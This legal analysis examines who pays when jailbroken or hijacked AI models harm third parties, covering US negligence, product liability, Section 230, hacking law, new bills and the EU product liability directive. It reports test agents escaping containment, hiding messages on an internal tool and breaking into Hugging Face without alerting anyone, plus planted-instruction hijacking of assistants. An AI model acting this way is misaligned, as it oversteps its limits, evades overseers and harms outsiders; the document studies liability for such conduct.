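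The bookkeeper's crime does not necessarily bar a claim against the developer. Courts generally hold a careless party responsible for somebody else's crime if the risk of that crime made the conduct careless. For instance, a landlord who leaves a building's front door unlocked for months may have to compensate a tenant attacked by an intruder. Developers train models to refuse to help with fraud because they expect people to ask for it, so they would struggle to argue that the bookkeeper's request was unforeseeable.

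If the pensioner's claim fails, the most likely reason is that she lost only money. The economic loss rule, which limits what the accountants can recover from their supplier, can also block claims between strangers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court denied the businesses a negligence claim because the gas company had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. The pensioner could reply that the bookkeeper took her money directly, whereas the businesses lost money because the leak had harmed other people. The rule would not block claims by people injured by a bomb that the same model had helped someone build.

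If an extortionist used a jailbroken agent to break into a hospital's systems, the hospital would have a stronger claim in some ways. The developer's logs might show that the model carried out most of the attack, and wrecked equipment would count as property damage. But the developer would point to any software the hospital had failed to patch, and in most states a court would reduce the award by the hospital's share of the fault.

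The pensioner could also sue the accounting firm. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, but courts usually don't count fraud committed purely for the employee's own gain. Her claim would be stronger if she could show that the firm had ignored signs of the fraud, such as a log full of letters from a bank.

### When a hijacked agent exposes a client

If a stranger hijacks the accountants' assistant and steals a client's tax file, the client will probably sue the firm first, because the firm collected the file, connected the assistant to it and set the assistant's permissions.

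*Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) shows how such a claim can succeed. Hackers stole data on about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania health system and used some of it to file false tax returns. The state's supreme court held that the employer owed the employees a duty of care, despite the hackers' crime, because it had created the risk by collecting the data and storing it on internet-connected computers without adequate protection. The court also held that the employees could claim for purely financial losses. Courts in other states may disagree, but the reasoning closely fits the case of the accountants, who gave one agent access to client files, strangers' emails and a way to send messages out, a combination security specialists had warned against.

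The client still has to show damage, which may be difficult if a thief copied a file but never used it. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses, and the Supreme Court let only those people claim damages in federal court. The risk of future harm to the other 6,332 was not enough. Some state courts are more generous. California also lets people claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a loss, when a business's poor security leads to the theft of certain personal data. That law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so many small accounting firms are exempt.

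People with no connection to the firm have a weaker claim because they never entrusted it with anything. If the hijacked assistant sends a phishing email to a stranger the bookkeeper is due to meet, the stranger could still argue that the firm created the risk by letting the assistant send email unsupervised, and that the email was convincing because it came from the firm's own account.

A client who can't collect enough from a small firm might sue the developer. The developer would reply that it didn't choose the permissions, and that the firm could have prevented the theft with a short list of approved addresses. A court could still divide the blame between the firm and the developer, particularly if the model followed a planted instruction that most competing models would have ignored.

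### Whether a model is a defective product

Third parties can also bring product liability claims. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court let people claim against the maker of a car that had gone out of control and hit their vehicle. It reasoned that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers because they can't inspect a product or choose a safer one. The pensioner is in much the same position.

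A third party suing in product liability would first have to persuade the court that an AI model is a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, includes a finding that rules written for physical goods have produced inconsistent results for software and AI. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the federal court in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a user's suicide, accepted that a chatbot app could be a product because the claim concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed.

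The distinction between a product and the information it contains could decide a jailbreak case. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. A developer would argue that a jailbroken model's instructions are like the encyclopedia's contents, while the victim would argue that the defect was the failed safeguard.

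Even if the pensioner wins that argument, in many states she has to show that a safer design was feasible, which is close to proving negligence. Product liability also mainly covers injury and property damage, so she would again struggle to recover her savings. A patient who received the wrong dose because a clinic's AI assistant had read a planted instruction would have a much better case.

### The dispute over Section 230

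Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network when a user posts a fraudulent advertisement, but whether it also protects a developer whose model writes one is disputed.

The law's wording favours victims because anyone responsible for creating information even "in part" counts as its provider, and a model composes its answers. In a 2008 case against Roommates.com, a federal appeals court denied protection to a housing site for questions it had written and required users to answer. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the law's protection. Developers can reply that a model works from other people's text and does what the user asks. That argument is more convincing if the bookkeeper pasted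 in his own letter and asked only for better grammar.

Hijacking could bring the developer or deployer closer to protection under Section 230. If an agent forwards an attacker's phishing message word for word, the attacker provided the information. But victims can often avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a speeding car sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed. The appeals court let the case proceed because the claim concerned the company's own product, not anything a user had published. A client could similarly argue that the firm gave its assistant too much authority, regardless of who wrote the message.

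Congress could end the dispute. PYMNTS reports that a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would phase out Section 230. The draft would also make AI developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm, according to a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### Hacking law and intent

Victims of an intrusion can also sue the violator for certain losses under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, usually if these losses total at least $5,000 in a year. But the violator must generally have accessed a computer intentionally and without authorisation, and the Act rules out civil claims for negligently designed software.

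The criminal who used Claude to extort hospitals and public bodies had the intent the Act requires, and a stranger who plants instructions in an email to steal files has it too. Victims can sue these attackers if they can find them. Anthropic did not intend the extortion, and the accountants would not have intended the theft, so the Act gives victims little recourse against the developer or the deployer.

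When an AI agent breaks into a computer without anyone asking it to, there may be no violator. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026 that Congress had written the intent standard for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The Senate held the hearing because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company two months earlier.

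### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well an internal research model could hack. The most detailed public account comes from a later lawsuit, which drew on OpenAI's technical report and a separate report by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises that account.

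OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking. It meant to cut the agents off from the internet but give them access to an internal copy of one software tool. The agents turned that tool into a hidden message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by May 26, and took administrative control of the tool on June 26. OpenAI took the compromised copy offline on July 5 and restarted the tests on July 7. The agents soon built another message board.

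On July 10 and 11, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to enter Hugging Face's systems. In less than 13 hours, they had administrative control over several groups of its computers. Some wrote in their reasoning that the conduct was "out of scope and unethical", but none tried to alert a human. There were about 700 agents according to the lawsuit, and 1,000 to 1,200 according to witnesses and reporters at the Senate hearing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

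The harm fell on a third party, since Hugging Face had neither built nor deployed the agents and had not asked them to do anything. This was not hijacking, because nobody had planted an instruction for the agents to find. Nor was it jailbreaking, because no user had persuaded a model to bypass its safeguards, and OpenAI had switched off the relevant filters itself. A model could have perfect scores on tests of resistance to hijacking and jailbreaking and still do what these agents did.

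The lack of a human attacker weakens a claim under hacking law, because perhaps nobody had the required intent. But it strengthens a negligence claim, because OpenAI can't blame an intervening criminal. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it can't blame a customer either. Restarting the tests two days after taking a compromised tool offline would be strong evidence of carelessness. If a court applied the economic loss rule strictly, Hugging Face would still have to show more than the cost of its own clean-up. It might argue that altered systems and data count as damaged property.

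Other developers face the same uncertainty. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had escaped during testing and breached other organisations. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

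### Two lawsuits that would not pay Hugging Face

On September 29, 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to do so. Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under that law, so LASST relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue if they have lost money or property because of a business's unlawful conduct. LASST's claimed loss is dozens of hours of staff time spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision gives this theory some support, because it let a doctors' association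 sue an insurer based on 200 to 250 hours that its staff had diverted to the problem.

LASST also relies on California's AB 316, which stops OpenAI from blaming the agents. But the computer crime law requires knowledge, so LASST must still prove what OpenAI knew. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. The events of July 5 may help LASST, but OpenAI could have known that agents had compromised an internal tool without knowing that they would attack an outside company. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

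California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on November 16. It accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with the public's health or safety. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Some of the agents reached other organisations' employee records, which included names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces.

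A public nuisance claim works better for Bonta than one under hacking law because he doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to break into anything. The claim also avoids the economic loss rule because the state is asking for an order to stop the harm, not for compensation.

Neither suit would compensate the victims. LASST is asking for court orders and its legal fees. California is asking for an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would come to $200,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The fines could be far larger if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled. The employees whose records the agents reached would have to bring their own claims, and they would have the same trouble proving damage as the people in *TransUnion*.

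### Violence against people who never used the chatbot

Some third parties have suffered injuries that the law readily compensates. In August 2025 a Connecticut man killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. Adams had never agreed to OpenAI's terms, and no one could accuse her of misusing the product, as OpenAI accused Adam Raine of doing.

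British Columbia has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. According to Bot Mutiny, the province alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by warning police about the attacker's use of ChatGPT.

The two cases rest on different duties. Adams's estate argues that ChatGPT made her son more dangerous, while British Columbia argues that OpenAI should have acted on what it knew. American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else, but there are exceptions. In *Tarasoff* (1976), a patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that the therapist had to take reasonable care to protect her. That duty came from the therapist's relationship with the patient and from the threat against a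 particular person.

OpenAI would argue that it isn't anyone's therapist and that a violent conversation may be fiction. A broad duty to warn could also lead it to report many harmless users to the police. Its position would be weaker if its staff had reviewed the account and recognised a serious threat, because the court would then be judging one informed decision rather than OpenAI's ability to monitor every user.

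These suits don't depend on a jailbreak. A chatbot may encourage a delusion without ever receiving a request it should have refused, so the victims' lawyers will concentrate on how it was designed and monitored. The outcomes are hard to predict. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that few precedents establish who pays for harm by rogue agents or how careful developers must be. Liability for violence linked to chatbots is hardly more settled.

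Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and in September it asked for an order blocking the development of models without independent oversight. According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, any penalties or damages in a suit of this kind go to the state.

### The administration's reliance on existing law

The Trump administration wants to use liability to achieve much of what safety rules might otherwise achieve. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland reports that President Trump also said the Justice Department should intervene if models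 get out of hand.

This view has some merit, because courts can apply general principles to a new technology without predicting how it will develop, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for precautions that regulators missed. Ohm made a similar point at the hearing, calling the common law flexible enough to deal with new situations. He also thought the Federal Trade Commission could act against AI companies under its power over unfair and deceptive practices.

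Bessent's principle goes further than the law he relies on. A creator is currently liable only if a victim can overcome the obstacles described above, and the pensioner probably can't. Hacking law provides no stronger basis for liability. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

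On October 9 the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. It did not say what would happen to a company that refused. Nine days earlier, Ohm had testified that current law doesn't require AI companies to report when somebody hacks or exploits their most advanced models. Without such reports, victims may never learn that a model was involved, and then they can't sue its developer.

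### The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap in hacking law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out its main terms:

- **Operators** would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
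- **Developers** would face both kinds of liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was able to hack.
- **The US attorney general and state attorneys general** could prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the hacking offences.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard, and negligence is not usually a crime. The senators mean it to be severe, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that the agents could hack, since it was testing them for that ability, so the dispute would be about safeguards.

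The bill would help victims of ordinary hijacking less. The accountants would not be liable as operators, because they would not know that their assistant was about to break into anything. A client would have to show that the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and that the theft counted as hacking. The pensioner would recover nothing under the bill, because she was not hacked.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, so the draft is much closer to strict liability than the senators' bill. The draft applies when a developer's agents cause harm. Because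 the bookkeeper posted the letter himself, the pensioner might still have to persuade a court that the assistant harmed her.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced in 2025 with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would allow claims for defective design and failure to warn, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model could therefore be sued as a developer, though the victim would have to find them first. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm on the developers of the most powerful systems.

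| Proposal | Who would pay | Does reasonable care protect a developer? | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Yes, if its safeguards were reasonable | Damage or loss from hacking by agents |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | No | Harm that agents cause to third parties |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and some deployers | For some claims | Harm from AI products |
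| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Developers of the most powerful systems | No | Catastrophic harm |

Neither of the 2026 congressional proposals appears to have become law by December. Trahan's was a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Reports conflict on whether the senators had introduced their bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on October 1 that they had, while LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

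### The case for strict liability

Weil has argued since 2024 that courts or legislatures should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they already treat blasting with explosives. Someone who blasts rock must pay for damage to the neighbours' houses even if the work was careful, because the neighbours didn't choose the risk and care can't remove all of it.

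Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care does not have to pay for the harm its model still causes. Suppose such a developer expects a $30 million profit from releasing a model that will cause $50 million of harm to outsiders despite every reasonable precaution. It would owe nothing under negligence, so it would release the model. Under strict liability it would lose $20 million, so it would wait until it could make the model safer. In a negligence case, a court must also identify the precaution the developer failed to take. That is difficult when nobody knows how to make an agent fully reliable and the developer holds the evidence about training and testing. The Future of Life Institute makes this second point about its own bill and adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can't test or repair the model.

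Strict liability alone wouldn't cover disasters too large for any company to pay for. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose that for every 1,000 accidents costing $1 million each, there is one disaster costing $100 billion, and the developer has only $2 billion. The disaster would leave $98 billion unpaid. Spreading that over the smaller accidents would add $98 million in punitive damages to each, so the developer would face close to the full expected cost of the harm from its model.

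Current law would make such awards hard to sustain. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award would be 98 times the compensation. Calculating it also requires an estimate of how often a small accident becomes a disaster, which no existing test can provide.

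### Blame, innovation and open release

Many people will feel that the criminal should pay, not the developer. A carmaker doesn't compensate a bank when robbers escape in its car, and making it do so would raise prices for honest drivers. The stronger argument for making the developer pay is that its model added to the harm and the developer could have reduced it. Victims can also argue that the criminal is often abroad, unknown or penniless, and that the developer could recover its money from him if he were caught. Those are reasons to want another defendant, but they don't explain why it should be the developer. If the developer is liable because its model added to the harm, strict liability should cover only the added harm, and proving how much the model added is as difficult as it is under negligence.

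This objection doesn't apply when there is no human attacker. No person chose to attack Hugging Face, so if OpenAI doesn't pay, Hugging Face bears the loss. Strict liability is much easier to defend for agents that act on their own than for chatbots that fraudsters misuse.

Critics also expect liability to slow innovation. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that two of Hawley's earlier bills would set back American AI and the economy. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst and other Republicans worried about falling behind China. In the example above, the delay would be a mistake if the model also brought $100 million of benefits to people who never paid for it, perhaps through better medicine. The developer would consider only its own $20 million loss. This objection, which Herbosch raised, is serious, though it applies to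 any product that is both useful and dangerous. Subsidies could address it without leaving victims to bear their own losses.

Strict liability might harm open release most. An insurer might refuse to cover published weights, because the developer can't monitor or recall them and the insurer would have to price a risk with no end date or upper limit. A large company could perhaps release a model without insurance, but a university probably couldn't. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. Strict liability could affect smaller developers in much the same way as a ban.

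How much this should count against strict liability depends on why insurance is unavailable. If insurers refuse because they expect a model to cause more harm than its developer could pay for, the refusal is useful information, and the developer should probably not release the model. If they refuse only because they have no data to set a price, the rule would also block models that do far more good than harm. Insurers still have little of this data for AI, so the second explanation is plausible for many small models.

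A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. Ohm recommended strict liability only for serious physical injury or death linked to an AI-related cyberattack, and also recommended letting consumers sue developers and deployers under federal hacking law. Small releases would carry less legal risk, because most are unlikely to cause such harm. Most victims of the frauds and data thefts on record would still have to bear their own losses, including the pensioner who lost $20,000.

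## What the European Union's product liability rules cover

From December 9, 2026, people in Germany can claim compensation from the maker of a defective AI product that injures them, without proving that the maker was careless. The rules cover injuries, damaged belongings and lost private data, but hijackers and fraudsters mostly take money and secrets. Even if the pensioner and the accounting firm were in Germany, the pensioner probably couldn't recover her savings, and the firm couldn't recover money stolen by a hijacker.

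*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability directive. Lawyers used to argue about whether software was a product. Under the new directive, software, including AI systems, is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive has binding articles and a preamble of numbered recitals, which courts use to interpret the articles. Several of the points that matter most for jailbreaking appear only in the recitals, so they are less certain than the rest.

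The new directive covers products that companies first supply or use in the EU after December 8, 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the cutoff from December 9, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. Models already on sale stay under the old rules until an update changes them substantially.

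Each member state has to put the directive into its own law by December 9, and some will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from about August, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts and seven had taken early steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

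A victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. In a country that misses the deadline, victims would have to rely on the old national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

### Who can claim, and for what

Any natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company, can claim compensation. The victim doesn't need to have bought or used the product or accepted any terms, so an injured bystander has the same right as an injured user.

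The European Union's product liability rules cover only a few kinds of damage. These include death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The rules also cover damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data for work at all. If a hijacked agent ruined a laptop that the bookkeeper used at home and at work, he could claim for the laptop but not for any files he used for work. The old rules excluded the first €500 of property damage. Januschewsky notes that this threshold has been removed, so small claims are now possible.

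Purely financial loss and invasions of privacy alone don't qualify for compensation, and the recitals distinguish destroying data from leaking it. If a hijacked agent emailed out a user's family videos and deleted the originals, as in CAISI's ransom test, the user could claim for the deletion, unless a free backup existed, but not for the theft.

| What happened | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's hijacked assistant pays a thief | No | Companies can't claim, and the loss is purely financial |
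| The bookkeeper's hijacked assistant spends his money at a fake shop | Probably not | Purely financial loss |
| A thief copies a client's tax file | No | A leak doesn't destroy the data |
| A fraudster with a jailbroken model takes the pensioner's savings | Probably not | Purely financial loss |
| A hijacked assistant deletes the bookkeeper's family photos | Yes, if restoring them costs money or is impossible | Private data |
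| A clinic's hijacked assistant changes a patient's dose | Yes, if the product was defective | Personal injury |
| A bomb built with a jailbroken model's help injures a passer-by | Uncertain | Injury counts, but the defect is disputable |

The client whose tax file was stolen may still have a claim under EU data protection law, which the directive leaves in place. That law lets people claim compensation for breaches of its rules, usually from the organisation that held their data. But the directive itself does not cover leaked private data, which was the most common result of the demonstrated hijackings that Wang and colleagues catalogued.

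The directive does not cover a deployer's business losses, however defective the product was. A self-employed accountant, as a natural person, could claim for an injury but not for a wiped client database. For business losses, deployers have to rely on their contracts and insurance, as they do in the United States.

### Several companies, one victim

Suppose a software company builds the clinic's assistant on a model bought from a developer. The software company is the assistant's manufacturer, and the developer is the manufacturer of a component. If the model's weakness made the assistant defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. If a court awards €1 million and the software company can pay only €200,000, the patient can collect the other €800,000 from the developer. The two companies can then dispute how much of the total each should pay.

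The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the assistant's design. For example, it could point out that the software company let the assistant change doses without a doctor's approval. That argument would be stronger if the model resisted planted instructions about as well as competing models.

The clinic is a deployer, and a deployer that only uses a finished product isn't its manufacturer. Januschewsky takes this view of a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to prepare client letters. But the directive also defines anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. A clinic or accounting firm that assembles its own agent from a purchased model and connected tools might therefore count as one, and courts will have to decide how much setup amounts to development.

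Neither a contract nor national law can limit what a liable company owes to the injured person. A clause that caps the developer's liability at a year's fees would not affect the patient's claim. Companies can still use contracts to divide the cost among themselves, and larger manufacturers can agree not to recover their losses from small software suppliers.

### Hijacking as a security defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals to the European Union's rules, a security weakness can make a product defective, and a warning isn't enough to make a defective product safe. This position on warnings is stricter than Herbosch's proposal, under which a clear warning would shift some responsibility to the deployer.

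Attackers have hijacked every major model, some far more often than others, so it is hard to say how much resistance to hijacking the public can expect. The maker of an easily hijacked model could rely on the rule that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The patient could reply that an assistant with power over doses needs stronger protection than one that summarises email, and that the maker should have added limits outside the model if the model couldn't be trusted.

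A maker also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. This defence shouldn't help makers much with hijacking, which developers have known about for years even though nobody can fully prevent it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, as the directive allows, while Germany will keep it for most products.

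Makers are not normally liable for defects that arise after a product leaves their control. But a company that can still supply updates keeps control of its software and remains liable if a missing security update causes an injury. A developer that hosts its own model can change the model at any time, so it could hardly claim to have lost control. The directive doesn't create a general duty to publish updates, and a court can reduce the compensation of a victim who carelessly failed to install one.

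The rule on attackers helps victims most. If a defect and somebody else's act together caused the damage, the court can't reduce the maker's liability because of that act. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. If a court thought the stranger who planted the instruction was 70% to blame for the patient's injury, the maker would still owe the patient full compensation, and would have to find the stranger to recover any of it. The clinic's carelessness about permissions wouldn't reduce the patient's claim against the maker either. In the United States, a developer could hope that a court would blame the attacker or assign some of the fault to the clinic.

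### Jailbreaking and foreseeable misuse

The rule on attackers applies only if the product was defective. A passer-by injured by a bomb would have to show that a model was defective because someone got past its safeguards, and the directive gives her less help in proving this.

Courts judge a product by its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the recitals, this includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or a child behaving as children predictably do. Another recital, on when courts should presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A teenager in distress who persuades a chatbot to answer after it has refused fits both descriptions fairly well, but a bomb-maker doesn't fit the second, because the behaviour is predictable but unlawful.

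The passer-by could answer that courts must consider all the circumstances, and that developers advertise and test their safeguards because they expect criminals to attack them. She might also rely on a rule that lets courts judge products meant to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, by whether they prevented it. That rule would fit a filter sold separately to block dangerous requests better than it would fit a general-purpose chatbot.

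A developer could also argue that the model only supplied information. The new directive's recitals treat an AI system as a product but say that information, including the content of media files and e-books, is not one. The EU's top court made a similar distinction under the old directive in *Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

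The comparison is reasonable for a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb, although the victim could cite the failed safeguard, as she could in the United States. It is much weaker for an agent. If an extortionist used a jailbroken agent to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient was harmed as a result, the patient's complaint would be about what the software did. The patient might have a claim, but the hospital would not, because it is an organisation.

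### What the victim has to prove

Victims have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and present it in an understandable form. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a victim can rely on a breach of rules such as those in the EU AI Act.

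Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The victim then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make this presumption easier to use, but Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits that. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

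These rules fit the case of the clinic's patient well. He could ask for the records of what the assistant read before it changed the dose, and for the developer's hijacking tests. If the records showed a planted instruction, the link between the weakness and his injury would be fairly clear.

The rules do less for a passer-by hurt by a bomb whose maker may have used a model. She needs some evidence that a model was involved before her claim is plausible, and usually only the police or the developer will have it. Even with the full conversation, she may face the argument that the bomb-maker could have used another model or a library book. The developer's files can't show what he would have done without the model. A court might also decide that this question is not a technical difficulty, and she would then have to prove causation to her country's ordinary standard of proof.

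### Open models and developers outside the EU

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would probably be exempt. If a company then builds that model into a product, the company is liable for the model's defects.

The position of a business that gives away a model's weights is less certain, because supplying something free of charge can still be commercial. Januschewsky isn't certain but thinks the business context would probably matter more than the price. A developer that also sells access to a hosted version would struggle to describe the free release as non-commercial. Some open-weight licences also restrict what people may do with the model, so those models may not be open-source in the directive's sense.

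Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially can count as its manufacturer. That could include someone who removes a model's safeguards and sells it to criminals, though the seller may be as hard to find as the buyers. The original developer would argue that the defect arose after release and outside its control, since it can't patch downloaded copies.

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that handles the product's storage and delivery can be liable. These rules work best for physical goods. When someone downloads a Chinese model from the developer's website, there may be no importer, and no warehouse is involved.

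Distributors can become liable if they don't identify a responsible company in the EU, or their own supplier, within a month of a victim's request. A commercial site that hosts model downloads might count as a distributor. If it doesn't, the victim may have nobody in Europe to sue unless a European company built the model into its own product.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for victims whose losses fall outside product liability. It would have applied to claims based on fault, leaving each country to decide which kinds of loss to compensate. Both companies and individuals could have used it, so a hospital attacked with a jailbroken agent might have benefited. The pensioner might have benefited too, if her country's law compensated purely financial loss. French law compensates such losses fairly readily,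 while German negligence law mostly excludes them.

The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before a victim sued. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output or its failure to produce a needed one. The pensioner would still have had to prove that the developer broke a duty meant to prevent her kind of loss, and that the letter caused her loss. An ordinary writing assistant would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the disclosure rules might not have helped her. The proposal would have made some third parties' claims easier to prove, but developers would still not have been liable for harm they had taken reasonable care to avoid.

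The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The Commission also saw no prospect of agreement on the text.

The attacks by AI agents in 2026 revived the argument. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute described lawmakers' concern that companies' experiments can harm European people and businesses that existing law doesn't fully protect. The attack on Hugging Face supports this concern. Hugging Face is a company, so it couldn't claim under the product liability directive, and OpenAI had not yet put the agents on the market.

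When the European Parliament debated AI in October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new law that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That is a fair objection to more safety rules, but a fine under the AI Act doesn't compensate the person the company harmed.

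## Safety rules set in advance for each group

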